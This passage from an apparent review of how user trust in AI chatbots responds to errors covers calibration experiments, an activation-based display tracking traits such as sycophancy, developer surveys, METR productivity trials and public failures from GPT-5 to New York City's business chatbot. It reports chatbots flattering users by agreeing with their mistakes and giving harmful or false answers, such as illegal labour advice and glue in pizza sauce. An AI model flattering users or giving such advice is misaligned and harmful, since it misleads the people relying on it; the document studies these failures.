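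The overconfident AI's scores were about ten points too high throughout, but the photos it was more often right about still got higher scores. Participants would have done better to subtract ten points, which would have given them the same information as people with the matched scores. Instead, they seem to have treated the miscalibration as a sign that the AI was bad at recognising cities, and they rated their trust in its predictions lower.

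This is clearer with the underconfident AI. Participants learned that it was better than its scores implied, so they had reason to rely on it more. But they adopted only slightly more of its answers than people without help did, and they trusted its predictions significantly less than people trusted those of the matched AI. Perhaps a plain correction, such as "when it says 60%, it is right about 70% of the time", would have worked better than a label, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

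The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the accuracy feedback, because the same people received both kinds of help. The feedback alone can't have revealed much, since the overconfident AI's average confidence score implied eight right answers in the ten practice photos and participants saw seven. Feedback helped the students tested by Jones and colleagues, but the advisers in that study differed far more in accuracy. Most users wouldn't do nearly enough practice to detect a gap of ten percentage points.

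Among people with matched scores, help increased the accuracy gain by only 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Such training may therefore do little for users when a model's confidence is already sound, and when the confidence is unsound, training users is a poor substitute for fixing it.

### Displays of a model's drift

All of these measures treat answers one at a time, but a chatbot's behaviour can also change over a long conversation. For example, it may become more flattering so gradually that the user doesn't notice. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a display that uses the model's neural activations to track such changes.

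The display covers six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each trait, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it showed the trait and while it showed the opposite. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. If a is the model's activity just before it replies, the trait's score is

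$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}$$

Each score measures how far the current activity lies in the direction of a trait. A chart shows all the scores after each message, and a panel shows how the selected trait has changed since the conversation began.

The researchers had 246 people chat with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two ten-minute sessions. No participant saw a display in the first session. In the second, participants saw no scores, a fixed chart based on the chatbot's initial instructions, or one that updated after every message. Participants rated the chatbot's traits before and after chatting, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the model's internal scores.

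The displays reduced this error by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the updating version did better than the fixed one by 0.32. The displays also made people less overconfident about their ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour.

But the display had shown participants the same scores that Karny and colleagues then used to judge the accuracy of their ratings, so some of the improvement may come from remembering the chart rather than understanding the chatbot. The scores look fairly sound, since they closely followed the strength of each trait that the researchers had asked for in test instructions.

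The experiment also did not measure whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the six traits, sycophancy is probably the most relevant to this ability, because a flattering chatbot may agree with a user's mistake. In simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages written to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, while those written to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. A user who watched the display for signs of flattery might therefore see little change, and a steady sycophancy score would not be a reason to believe the next answer.

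## Surveys, interviews and usage records

Experiments on trust mostly last minutes, and researchers decide which errors people see. Surveys and usage records cover months or years of ordinary use. But nobody counts how many of the model's answers were wrong in that time, so these sources can show that trust fell but not whether the drop was justified.

### People who have met hallucinations

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues ran an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's hallucinations. Most of the questions were open, so people could describe their experiences much as in an interview. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

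It is hard to tell from these figures how people react to hallucinations in everyday use, because only 68% of respondents said they had encountered any. Another 18% had not, and 14% were unsure. If the 49% who reported unchanged trust include everyone in these last two groups, only 25% of the people who had encountered a hallucination kept their trust intact. If they include no one from those groups, the share is 72%.

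The survey also caused some of the loss of trust it recorded, because it showed respondents an example of a hallucination. One respondent wrote that the example made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to give it up.

Of the respondents who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Well-written falsehoods lack this sign, so people probably base their trust on the clumsier errors. Some respondents were aware of this, including one who had not noticed any hallucinations but could not rule out having been misled.

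Few people said they had cut back much on ChatGPT. One had gone back to ordinary web searches for information, while another had become a bit suspicious but used it as much as before. However, Ryser and colleagues put these questions only to current users. They asked nothing further of the five people who said they never used language models, some because they didn't trust the quality. A study like this could easily miss people who had quit entirely after an error.

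Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than lose it. About 11% of respondents said they deliberately trusted ChatGPT less when more was at stake, and a quarter decided whether to check an answer based on what could happen if it was wrong. One respondent checked more when an error would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first two habits are sensible, but checking answers that seem illogical helps only with errors that look wrong.

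This is good evidence that people vary how carefully they use a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that their trust is calibrated, because the researchers did not measure how often ChatGPT was right on each respondent's questions. A few respondents wrote that they always verified answers, yet accepted ChatGPT's summaries without checking them.

### How often people say they check

In the same survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Ryser and colleagues cite two larger surveys that found less checking. In a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content, and in Germany only 27% did.

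The 11% and the 66% conflict less than they seem to. If the KPMG figure includes everyone who sometimes skips the check, the comparable figure from Ryser and colleagues is 62% (51 + 11). The EY result is harder to reconcile, because a larger share of people in the smaller survey said they always check than EY found checking regularly. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have brought in unusually careful users.

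People may also overstate how much they check. When Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people visited, 41% looked outside AI tools for all six questions, close to the 38% who say they always verify. But 32% never looked outside AI tools, about three times the share who say they never verify. The comparison is rough because Yazan and colleagues' participants had less reason to care about the answers than someone writing a university essay.

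### Developers' trust from 2024 to 2025

Programmers are a useful group to follow because they use AI heavily and can often test what it produces. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

In 2025, 84% of developers surveyed by Stack Overflow used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, according to the company's press release (2025). Only 33% trusted it, down from 43% a year earlier, according to LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025).

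Many articles give 29% instead of 33%. The 29% comes from a Stack Overflow blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which describes a fall in trust from 40% to 29%. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% of respondents somewhat trusted AI output and 2.7% highly trusted it, a total of 43%. The post's 40% matches only the first group, so its 29% probably also leaves out people who highly trusted the output. The 33% is the better figure because it includes everyone who expressed trust.

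The 2025 press release also states that 75% of users "don't trust AI answers". This is misleading, because Stack Overflow had asked developers when they would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding, not how accurate they thought AI was. The 75% were those who said they would do so when they didn't trust the AI's answer.

### Who answered the trust question

The fall in trust from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 may be due mostly to a change in who was asked. In 2024, 60,907 people answered Stack Overflow's question about use, and 61.8% of them, about 37,600, used AI tools. The trust question got 37,302 answers, so Stack Overflow apparently asked it only of people who used the tools. If Stack Overflow asked everyone in 2025, that year's results include people who had rejected AI.

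For example, if users' answers did not change between the two years and the 21% of respondents who did not use AI in 2025 all distrusted it, the share who trust AI would be 0.79 × 43%, or 34%.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 answers, with 21% non-users who all distrust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43% | 33% | 34% |
| Neither | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Distrust | 30% | 46% | 45% |

The same calculation works for the question about whether people view AI tools favourably, which in 2024 seems to have gone only to people who used them or planned to. Favourable answers fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and unfavourable ones rose from 6% to 20%. Adding the 16% who had no plans to use AI to the 2024 results, and assuming they all viewed it unfavourably, would give 60% favourable and 21% unfavourable, almost exactly the 2025 figures.

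The assumption is extreme, because some people who don't use AI presumably have no strong opinion of it. If so, users' trust did fall somewhat, but the survey is poor evidence that it collapsed. Stack Overflow's retrospective gives a different but mistaken reason for caution, that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer. In 2024, 27% of respondents had already chosen "neither trust nor distrust".

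Fewer developers may both use AI every day and distrust it than survey figures seem to suggest. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI daily and 47% distrusted it. Because these figures add up to less than 100%, they could describe entirely different people. The two groups surely overlap, but the published totals don't show by how much.

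LeadDev quotes Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, who reads the 2025 results as enthusiasm giving way to realism while developers learn where AI fits into their work. Her reading is plausible, and complaints in the survey support it. The most common frustration, reported by 66%, was solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% complained that AI-generated code takes a long time to debug. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes the developer's time. These complaints could help explain a large fall in trust, but it is uncertain whether trust fell that far.

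In India, 56% of developers trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, so a change in where respondents live could by itself move the overall figure. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and emails. Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site are presumably less likely to answer. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest, since it sells verified programming knowledge as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

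### The 2026 survey

Stack Overflow replaced its trust question in the next edition, so the apparent recovery may not reflect a real change in trust. More than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before (Stack Overflow, 2026). Respondents had previously rated accuracy from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", but this time 14,304 people chose the statement that best described them.

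| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Four of the six answers count as trust. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could say in 2026 that they trust output they can easily verify, and so be counted as trusting AI without having changed their opinion. Favourability is a better guide to the trend, and it hardly changed. In 2026, 62% viewed AI favourably and 22% unfavourably, compared with 60% and 20% in 2025.

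The new question is more informative than the old one, except about the trend. The most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was to rely on AI only when they verify its output. Someone who verifies an output doesn't need to trust it much, so this group may include people with very different beliefs about how often AI is right. Only 6.6% trust AI with important decisions at work.

Developers' reported use of AI fits these answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among those who use AI to develop software, 67% generate code in areas they know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or fix live systems. This looks like the specificity that Lee and See describe, in which users trust particular functions instead of the whole product. Developers therefore mostly use AI where they are best able to catch its errors,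 while people who ask a chatbot about medicine or law are usually poorly equipped to catch them.

### Customers who give up on chatbots

Gartner, a research company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 27% were willing to give a customer-service chatbot a second chance after a "negative experience". This is the starkest figure for how an error might drive people away. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results through an interview with Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst. Gartner sells companies advice on customer service, including how to introduce chatbots, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

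The 27% figure measures what people say they would do, not how many came back. Intentions can be a poor guide to later behaviour. In the parenting experiment, far more people chose a link to the chatbot than used it over the next three weeks. A "negative experience" also covers more than wrong answers. Keller's examples include chatbots that give generic information or make it harder to reach a person.

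Another of Gartner's comparisons is less convincing. While 49% of customers said they would have been willing to use a chatbot, only 7% had used one in their latest contact with a company. Keller attributes the gap to past bad experiences. But the 49% said they would have used a chatbot "if the company had provided one", which suggests that many had no chatbot to use.

If customers do leave after one failure, they won't find out when the product improves, which is the trap in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory of all-or-nothing adoption. But these customers may not have lost trust in AI generally. In their most recent contact with a company, they were about three times more likely to use an outside AI tool than the company's own chatbot.

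Customers can call a person instead of using a company's chatbot, an option most AI products don't offer. Gartner found that 87% of customers considered access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI. A student working late at night with no one to call may keep using a chatbot after an error that would make a bank customer phone the bank.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

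Even experienced users can misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

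A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had saved 20% of the time would conclude that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it.

Developers get quick feedback on whether their code works, but none on how long the task would have taken without AI. So they may judge each piece of AI-written code correctly and still be wrong about whether asking for it saved time. Writing a prompt and waiting may also feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. The same caution applies to other self-reports, such as Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 69% of people using AI agents at work said their productivity had risen.

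The slowdown finding itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
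| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers were slower with AI at first and later appeared to be faster. But both later intervals include zero, and Becker and colleagues call the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns readers not to treat the update as proof of an 18% gain.

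The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI would halve the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and make no difference to the rest. It would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the experiment will show no saving. Becker and colleagues therefore think the true gain was probably larger than their estimates, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also put some people off.

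Developers seem to have some sense of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain, compared with 6% overall. Developers' predictions were badly calibrated in the first trial, but such developers could still choose the right tasks for AI while overestimating the benefit on each one.

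Newer tools have probably made high expectations more reasonable. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. But it does show that a user who relied more on AI in late 2026 than a year earlier could have had good reason.

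Self-reported gains from AI have risen too, perhaps by too much. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity. If so, learning about other people's overconfidence made them more cautious, but METR can't tell whether it made them more accurate.

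### What usage records add

Logs don't rely on people's memory, but they need interpretation. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combines records of developers' work with a survey in which 61.3% said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted them, and 14.5% said it had fallen. Most respondents were satisfied (71%), while 11.3% were dissatisfied. All four percentages are consistent with a sample of 62 people, so they are rough estimates. They also come from people who had adopted the tools, and someone who had given up on AI early would be less likely to answer.

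*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes records from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026 its data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) had all grown several times faster than their output.

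Longer reviews could mean that developers have learned to check AI's work more carefully, which would be a good sign, or that there is more code to read, or worse code. Bugs per developer may have risen only because each developer produces more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying because more pull requests can't explain it, though larger pull requests could. Whatever the reason, checking evidently did not catch enough errors to keep incidents from rising.

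These records also show why users may not notice the problems caused by trusting AI too much. A developer who accepts faulty code from an AI saves time at once, but a colleague may spend longer reviewing it, and weeks later another may have to deal with an incident it caused. If the developer never hears about these problems, they have no reason to trust the AI less.

### Why use can rise while stated trust falls

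Even if users' trust has fallen less than the Stack Overflow figures suggest, people can clearly use AI more while trusting it less. They may simply have learned that an unreliable assistant is still worth using. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand. Asking an AI and checking its answer takes k minutes, the answer is right with probability p, and a wrong answer takes f minutes to fix. Using the AI saves time on average if

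$$k + (1-p)\,f < h$$

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes 15 minutes, and a wrong answer means starting again by hand. A user who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time expects to spend 21 minutes. If errors lower that estimate to 70%, the expected time rises to 33 minutes, and the user should keep using the AI because that is still less than an hour. Even at 40%, the expected time is 51 minutes. If the tool then gets faster or starts to handle more kinds of task, use will rise although trust has fallen.

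The result depends on how long the errors take to fix. Code that is almost right may take longer to repair than to write from scratch. If fixing it takes 90 minutes, a user who expects the AI to be right 40% of the time should expect to spend 69 minutes, and working by hand would be faster. The formula also assumes that the user catches every error. Someone who finds only half of them will think the AI saves more time than it does.

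On this account, lower trust combined with higher use is a sign of better calibration. Developers mostly use AI for code they understand, which supports this account. But testing calibration requires comparing people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy with how often it is right on their tasks, and none of the surveys here does that.

People may also keep using AI out of dependence, because they no longer want to work without it or no longer can. One developer told METR that going back to the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. That comparison doesn't suggest anything irrational, since a taxi is faster. The first METR trial is a better warning, because its participants would probably have gone on using a tool that slowed them down. But they would have done so because they overestimated its benefits, not because they distrusted it and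 felt unable to stop.

Pressure from managers could also raise employees' use of AI without raising their trust in it, but the evidence for this is thin. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey from April 2026, daily users and people in more senior roles drove the growth in AI agents, which one would not expect if managers were mainly pushing reluctant staff. Employer pressure also can't easily explain why METR's developers, who worked on open-source projects and chose their own tasks, refused to go without AI.

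Finally, average trust can fall because cautious people have started using AI. Suppose 44 of 100 developers use it, and half of them trust it. If 35 more start using it and only a fifth of those trust it, the share of users who trust AI drops from 50% to 37%, although nobody has changed their mind. Actual use among developers grew by this much between 2023 and 2025. The change in who answered Stack Overflow's trust question could have had an even larger effect.

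Surveying the same people every year would distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responds. AI companies could learn more from their own records, such as whether users come back after correcting a chatbot. A simple count would mislead them, because the heaviest users also see the most errors. If one answer in ten is wrong, someone who asks 1,000 questions gets about 100 wrong answers, while someone who asks ten gets about one. Errors would then seem to make people more loyal. A fair comparison would take users with similar habits and compare those who then got a wrong answer with those who didn't. Total use, such as ChatGPT's after the launch of GPT-5, can't show whether errors drive people away either, because new users can replace those who leave.

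## Product launches and failures in public

When an AI product fails in public, ordinary users run into errors that no researcher planned. Like Husk's clip, these cases are a biased sample, because people share absurd errors. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and gets one in a million absurdly wrong, it gives 1,000 absurd answers a day, enough to fill social media however good the rest are. A plausible wrong date or dosage rarely goes viral, so the errors that mislead the most people may cause no outcry.

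An outcry may also have little to do with errors. In September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov, which caused controversy by correctly contradicting President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot then stopped answering some political questions. It still debunked other claims, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

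### GPT-5: the promise and the errors

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". OpenAI also promised fewer hallucinations.

Within a day of GPT-5's launch, users were posting its mistakes. Quartz describes maps that labelled Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin", and a timeline with a president called "Willian H. Brusen". In another widely shared exchange, GPT-5 kept giving three as the number of b's in "blueberry". VentureBeat reports that it also failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (x is 0.79) and gave a wrong proof about whether 8.888… equals 9. The older GPT-4o did better on at least one of the maths problems the reporter tried.

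The algebra mistake is stronger evidence than the mislabeled maps against the claim that GPT-5 has expertise "in anything". Image generators often garble lettering, so "Onegon" on a map reveals little about how well the model answers geography questions. But a person with a doctorate would make neither mistake, so a user who judges an AI as they would judge a person has no reason to treat the two differently.

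Experienced users were often less critical. The developer Simon Willison called GPT-5 a new favourite model but "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before", according to The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day*. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* notes strong benchmark scores and argues that years of inflated promises had made disappointment likely. This expectation-violation account fits the case well, but no comparison group heard a modest announcement, and OpenAI changed two other things on the same day.

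### The faulty router and the loss of GPT-4o

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a set of models, some fast and some that reasoned at length, and a program chose between them for each question. Altman explained in an update, reproduced in Willison (2025), that this "autoswitcher" had broken for part of the first day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some users had therefore unknowingly asked a weaker model hard questions, much as Husk did with ChatGPT's voice mode a year later.

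The router fault probably caused some of the posted errors, but nobody has published a count. The fault cannot explain all the disappointment. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, as saying that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 "was not noticeably better". The router also made the product harder to judge even when it worked. A user who gets a good answer and then a poor one can't tell whether the second question was harder or went to a cheaper model.

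OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) counted complaints on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the week after the launch. Of 4,898 posts, 1,332 (27%) fell into at least one of three groups.

| Complaint | Posts | Share of all posts that week |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with or hatred of a product version | 598 | 12.2% |
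| Removal of GPT-4o and loss of control | 552 | 11.3% |
| Lost, deleted or missing conversations | 370 | 7.6% |

Nearly as many of the 1,332 complaints were about the removal of GPT-4o as about GPT-5 itself. Complaints about wrong answers would mostly fall in the GPT-5 group, which also includes people who disliked the model's manner. At least 30% of all the complaints involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI researchers had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as related to companionship or social and emotional issues.

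Many people who protested over GPT-4o did not dispute GPT-5's ability. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, wrote "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as a workflow built around it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger set of the campaign's posts and put about 15% under "Platform Response and Trust", which covers how users judged OpenAI's conduct. Users can lose trust in a company's willingness to keep a product stable and still believe what the product says.

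### How opinion and use changed

On the night GPT-5 launched, the odds that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in one hour on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, according to Quartz. Because the fall was so sudden, traders seem to have been reacting to one piece of news, perhaps a leaderboard score, rather than to a slow build-up of complaints. The bet was also about OpenAI's rank among its rivals, so a trader could have thought GPT-5 was excellent and still bet on Google.

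Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, offer a better measure of users' opinions. They collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to classify those about only one AI system as positive, neutral or negative. They then compared equal periods before and after each of 35 releases, using 46-day periods for OpenAI. The table shows the percentage-point change for five of the releases.

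| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 (August 2025) | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | +3.1 | −4.3 |

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI model with enough earlier posts for comparison. The share of negative posts rose ten points over a month and a half, a substantial change but not a collapse in opinion. Negative posts about OpenAI had been growing more common for years, rising from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025.

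The researchers also sorted posts by theme. Posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 points after GPT-5, posts about hype and disappointment by 8.8, and posts about removed features by 6.8. One post can belong to several themes, so these figures don't show how much of the discontent each theme accounts for. They are also rougher than the sentiment figures, because the researchers split the posts into 365 batches and checked each batch only for themes that had turned up in it.

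The comparison with GPT-4o counts against the idea that hype alone did the damage. After that launch, posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest change in any theme in the study, yet overall sentiment did not change significantly. Users mostly asked why they could not yet use the voice and video features OpenAI had demonstrated. A delayed feature may annoy people less than a new model that seems worse than the one it replaced.

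By the evening after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also promised to double their usage limits, adjust the router and make clear which model was answering. In October, Altman announced that a coming version would have a personality closer to what people liked about GPT-4o, according to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). GPT-5.1 followed in November. Negative posts then fell, but by less than half the amount they had risen after GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe this as de-escalation rather than enthusiasm.

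ChatGPT kept growing throughout. VentureBeat reports 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports over 800 million two months later. Total use is a weak measure of trust. It can hide some users leaving, but probably not a mass departure. If a fifth of August's users had left, ChatGPT would have needed about 240 million new ones by early October to reach 800 million.

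OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because free users could no longer choose it. Even so, the users who protested so loudly may have been a small share of ChatGPT's users.

### Galactica and Bard

Meta's Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, lasted a much shorter time. When its public demo opened in November 2022, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, promised in a tweet that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", as quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022). According to Silicon Republic, testers found that it wrote biased text that looked like science but was not. It also returned nothing for queries such as "racism" and "AIDS".

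The reaction came mainly from scientists on social media, and nobody seems to have measured it. Meta paused the demonstration after three days. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports LeCun's complaint that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". The demonstration did not return, though the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, notes that the model's code stayed available.

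OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks after Meta released Galactica. ChatGPT also invented references, but it became one of the fastest-growing products in history. OpenAI had called it a research preview and warned that it could give incorrect answers, while Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as a tool for scientific writing. OpenAI's more modest claim may have helped protect ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was also easier to use, and most of its users were not experts checking it against their own field.

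Google's Bard made its best-known mistake before the public could use it. In February 2023 Google presented Bard as a source of fresh, high-quality answers and published an advertisement in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. After Reuters reported the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% in a day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

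This is the largest sum linked to a chatbot's mistake, but it measures investors' fears about Google, not users' trust. Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before, so some of the fall may reflect worry about competition. Google said the mistake showed the need for rigorous testing. It opened Bard to the public in March and a year later renamed it Gemini, which is now one of the leading chatbots.

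### AI Overviews and Apple's news summaries

In May 2024, Google began placing AI-written summaries, AI Overviews, above its search results for everyone in the United States, with the slogan "let Google do the searching for you". Within days, some summaries included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a small rock every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

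Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts. It also said that AI Overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries, a figure that leaves out false summaries that broke no policy. By July 2025 the feature had two billion monthly users, though most of them were shown summaries they hadn't asked for when they searched.

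A Pew Research Center study of browsing records found that in March 2025, Americans clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with one. Some had surely got what they needed, but few were in a position to notice a mistake. Dangerous mistakes continued, and in January 2026 Google removed some health summaries after *The Guardian* found misleading advice in them, including about liver tests.

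Apple made a much smaller promise for its AI notification summaries, that they would save people time by shortening their alerts. Gadget Review's *Apple Disables AI News Summaries After Series of False Headlines* recounts that in December 2024 the feature condensed BBC news into a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The alerts appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps, according to Outlook Business' *Apple Made AI Mistakes?*, so readers might have blamed the BBC.

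News organisations and press-freedom groups led the complaints, and no survey seems to have recorded how iPhone owners felt. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that on 16 January 2025 Apple suspended AI summaries for news and entertainment apps and added a warning to summaries for other apps. The news summaries returned later that year as an option, with a notice that they might change a headline's meaning.

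### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts how reporters tested the chatbot in 2024. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

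Mayor Eric Adams replied that the city would fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". Officials improved some answers, apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal advice. A business owner who followed that warning would have had little reason to use the chatbot, since it was meant for checking the law.

The chatbot stayed online for nearly two more years. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, had to close a $12 billion budget gap, and a member of his team who had read the reporting suggested cutting the chatbot. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. There are no published figures on whether business owners had stopped using it or how many had followed its advice.

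### Why some products survived

| Product | How people met it | What they could use instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Default in an app they already used | Rival chatbots, and soon GPT-4o | Kept and improved |
| Galactica | Separate demonstration | Existing research tools | Withdrawn after three days |
| Bard | Advertisement, before release | Ordinary search | Released, now Gemini |
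| AI Overviews | Shown automatically in search | The links below the summary | Kept and improved |
| Apple's news summaries | Built into the phone | The original headline | Suspended, then returned as an option |
| New York's chatbot | Separate city webpage | The city's website | Withdrawn after more than two years |

The boldness of a claim did not predict whether the product survived. Altman made perhaps the boldest claim, and GPT-5 lasted, while Apple had promised little and still suspended its news summaries. Bold claims may explain how angry or amused people were, but that anger did not decide which products survived.

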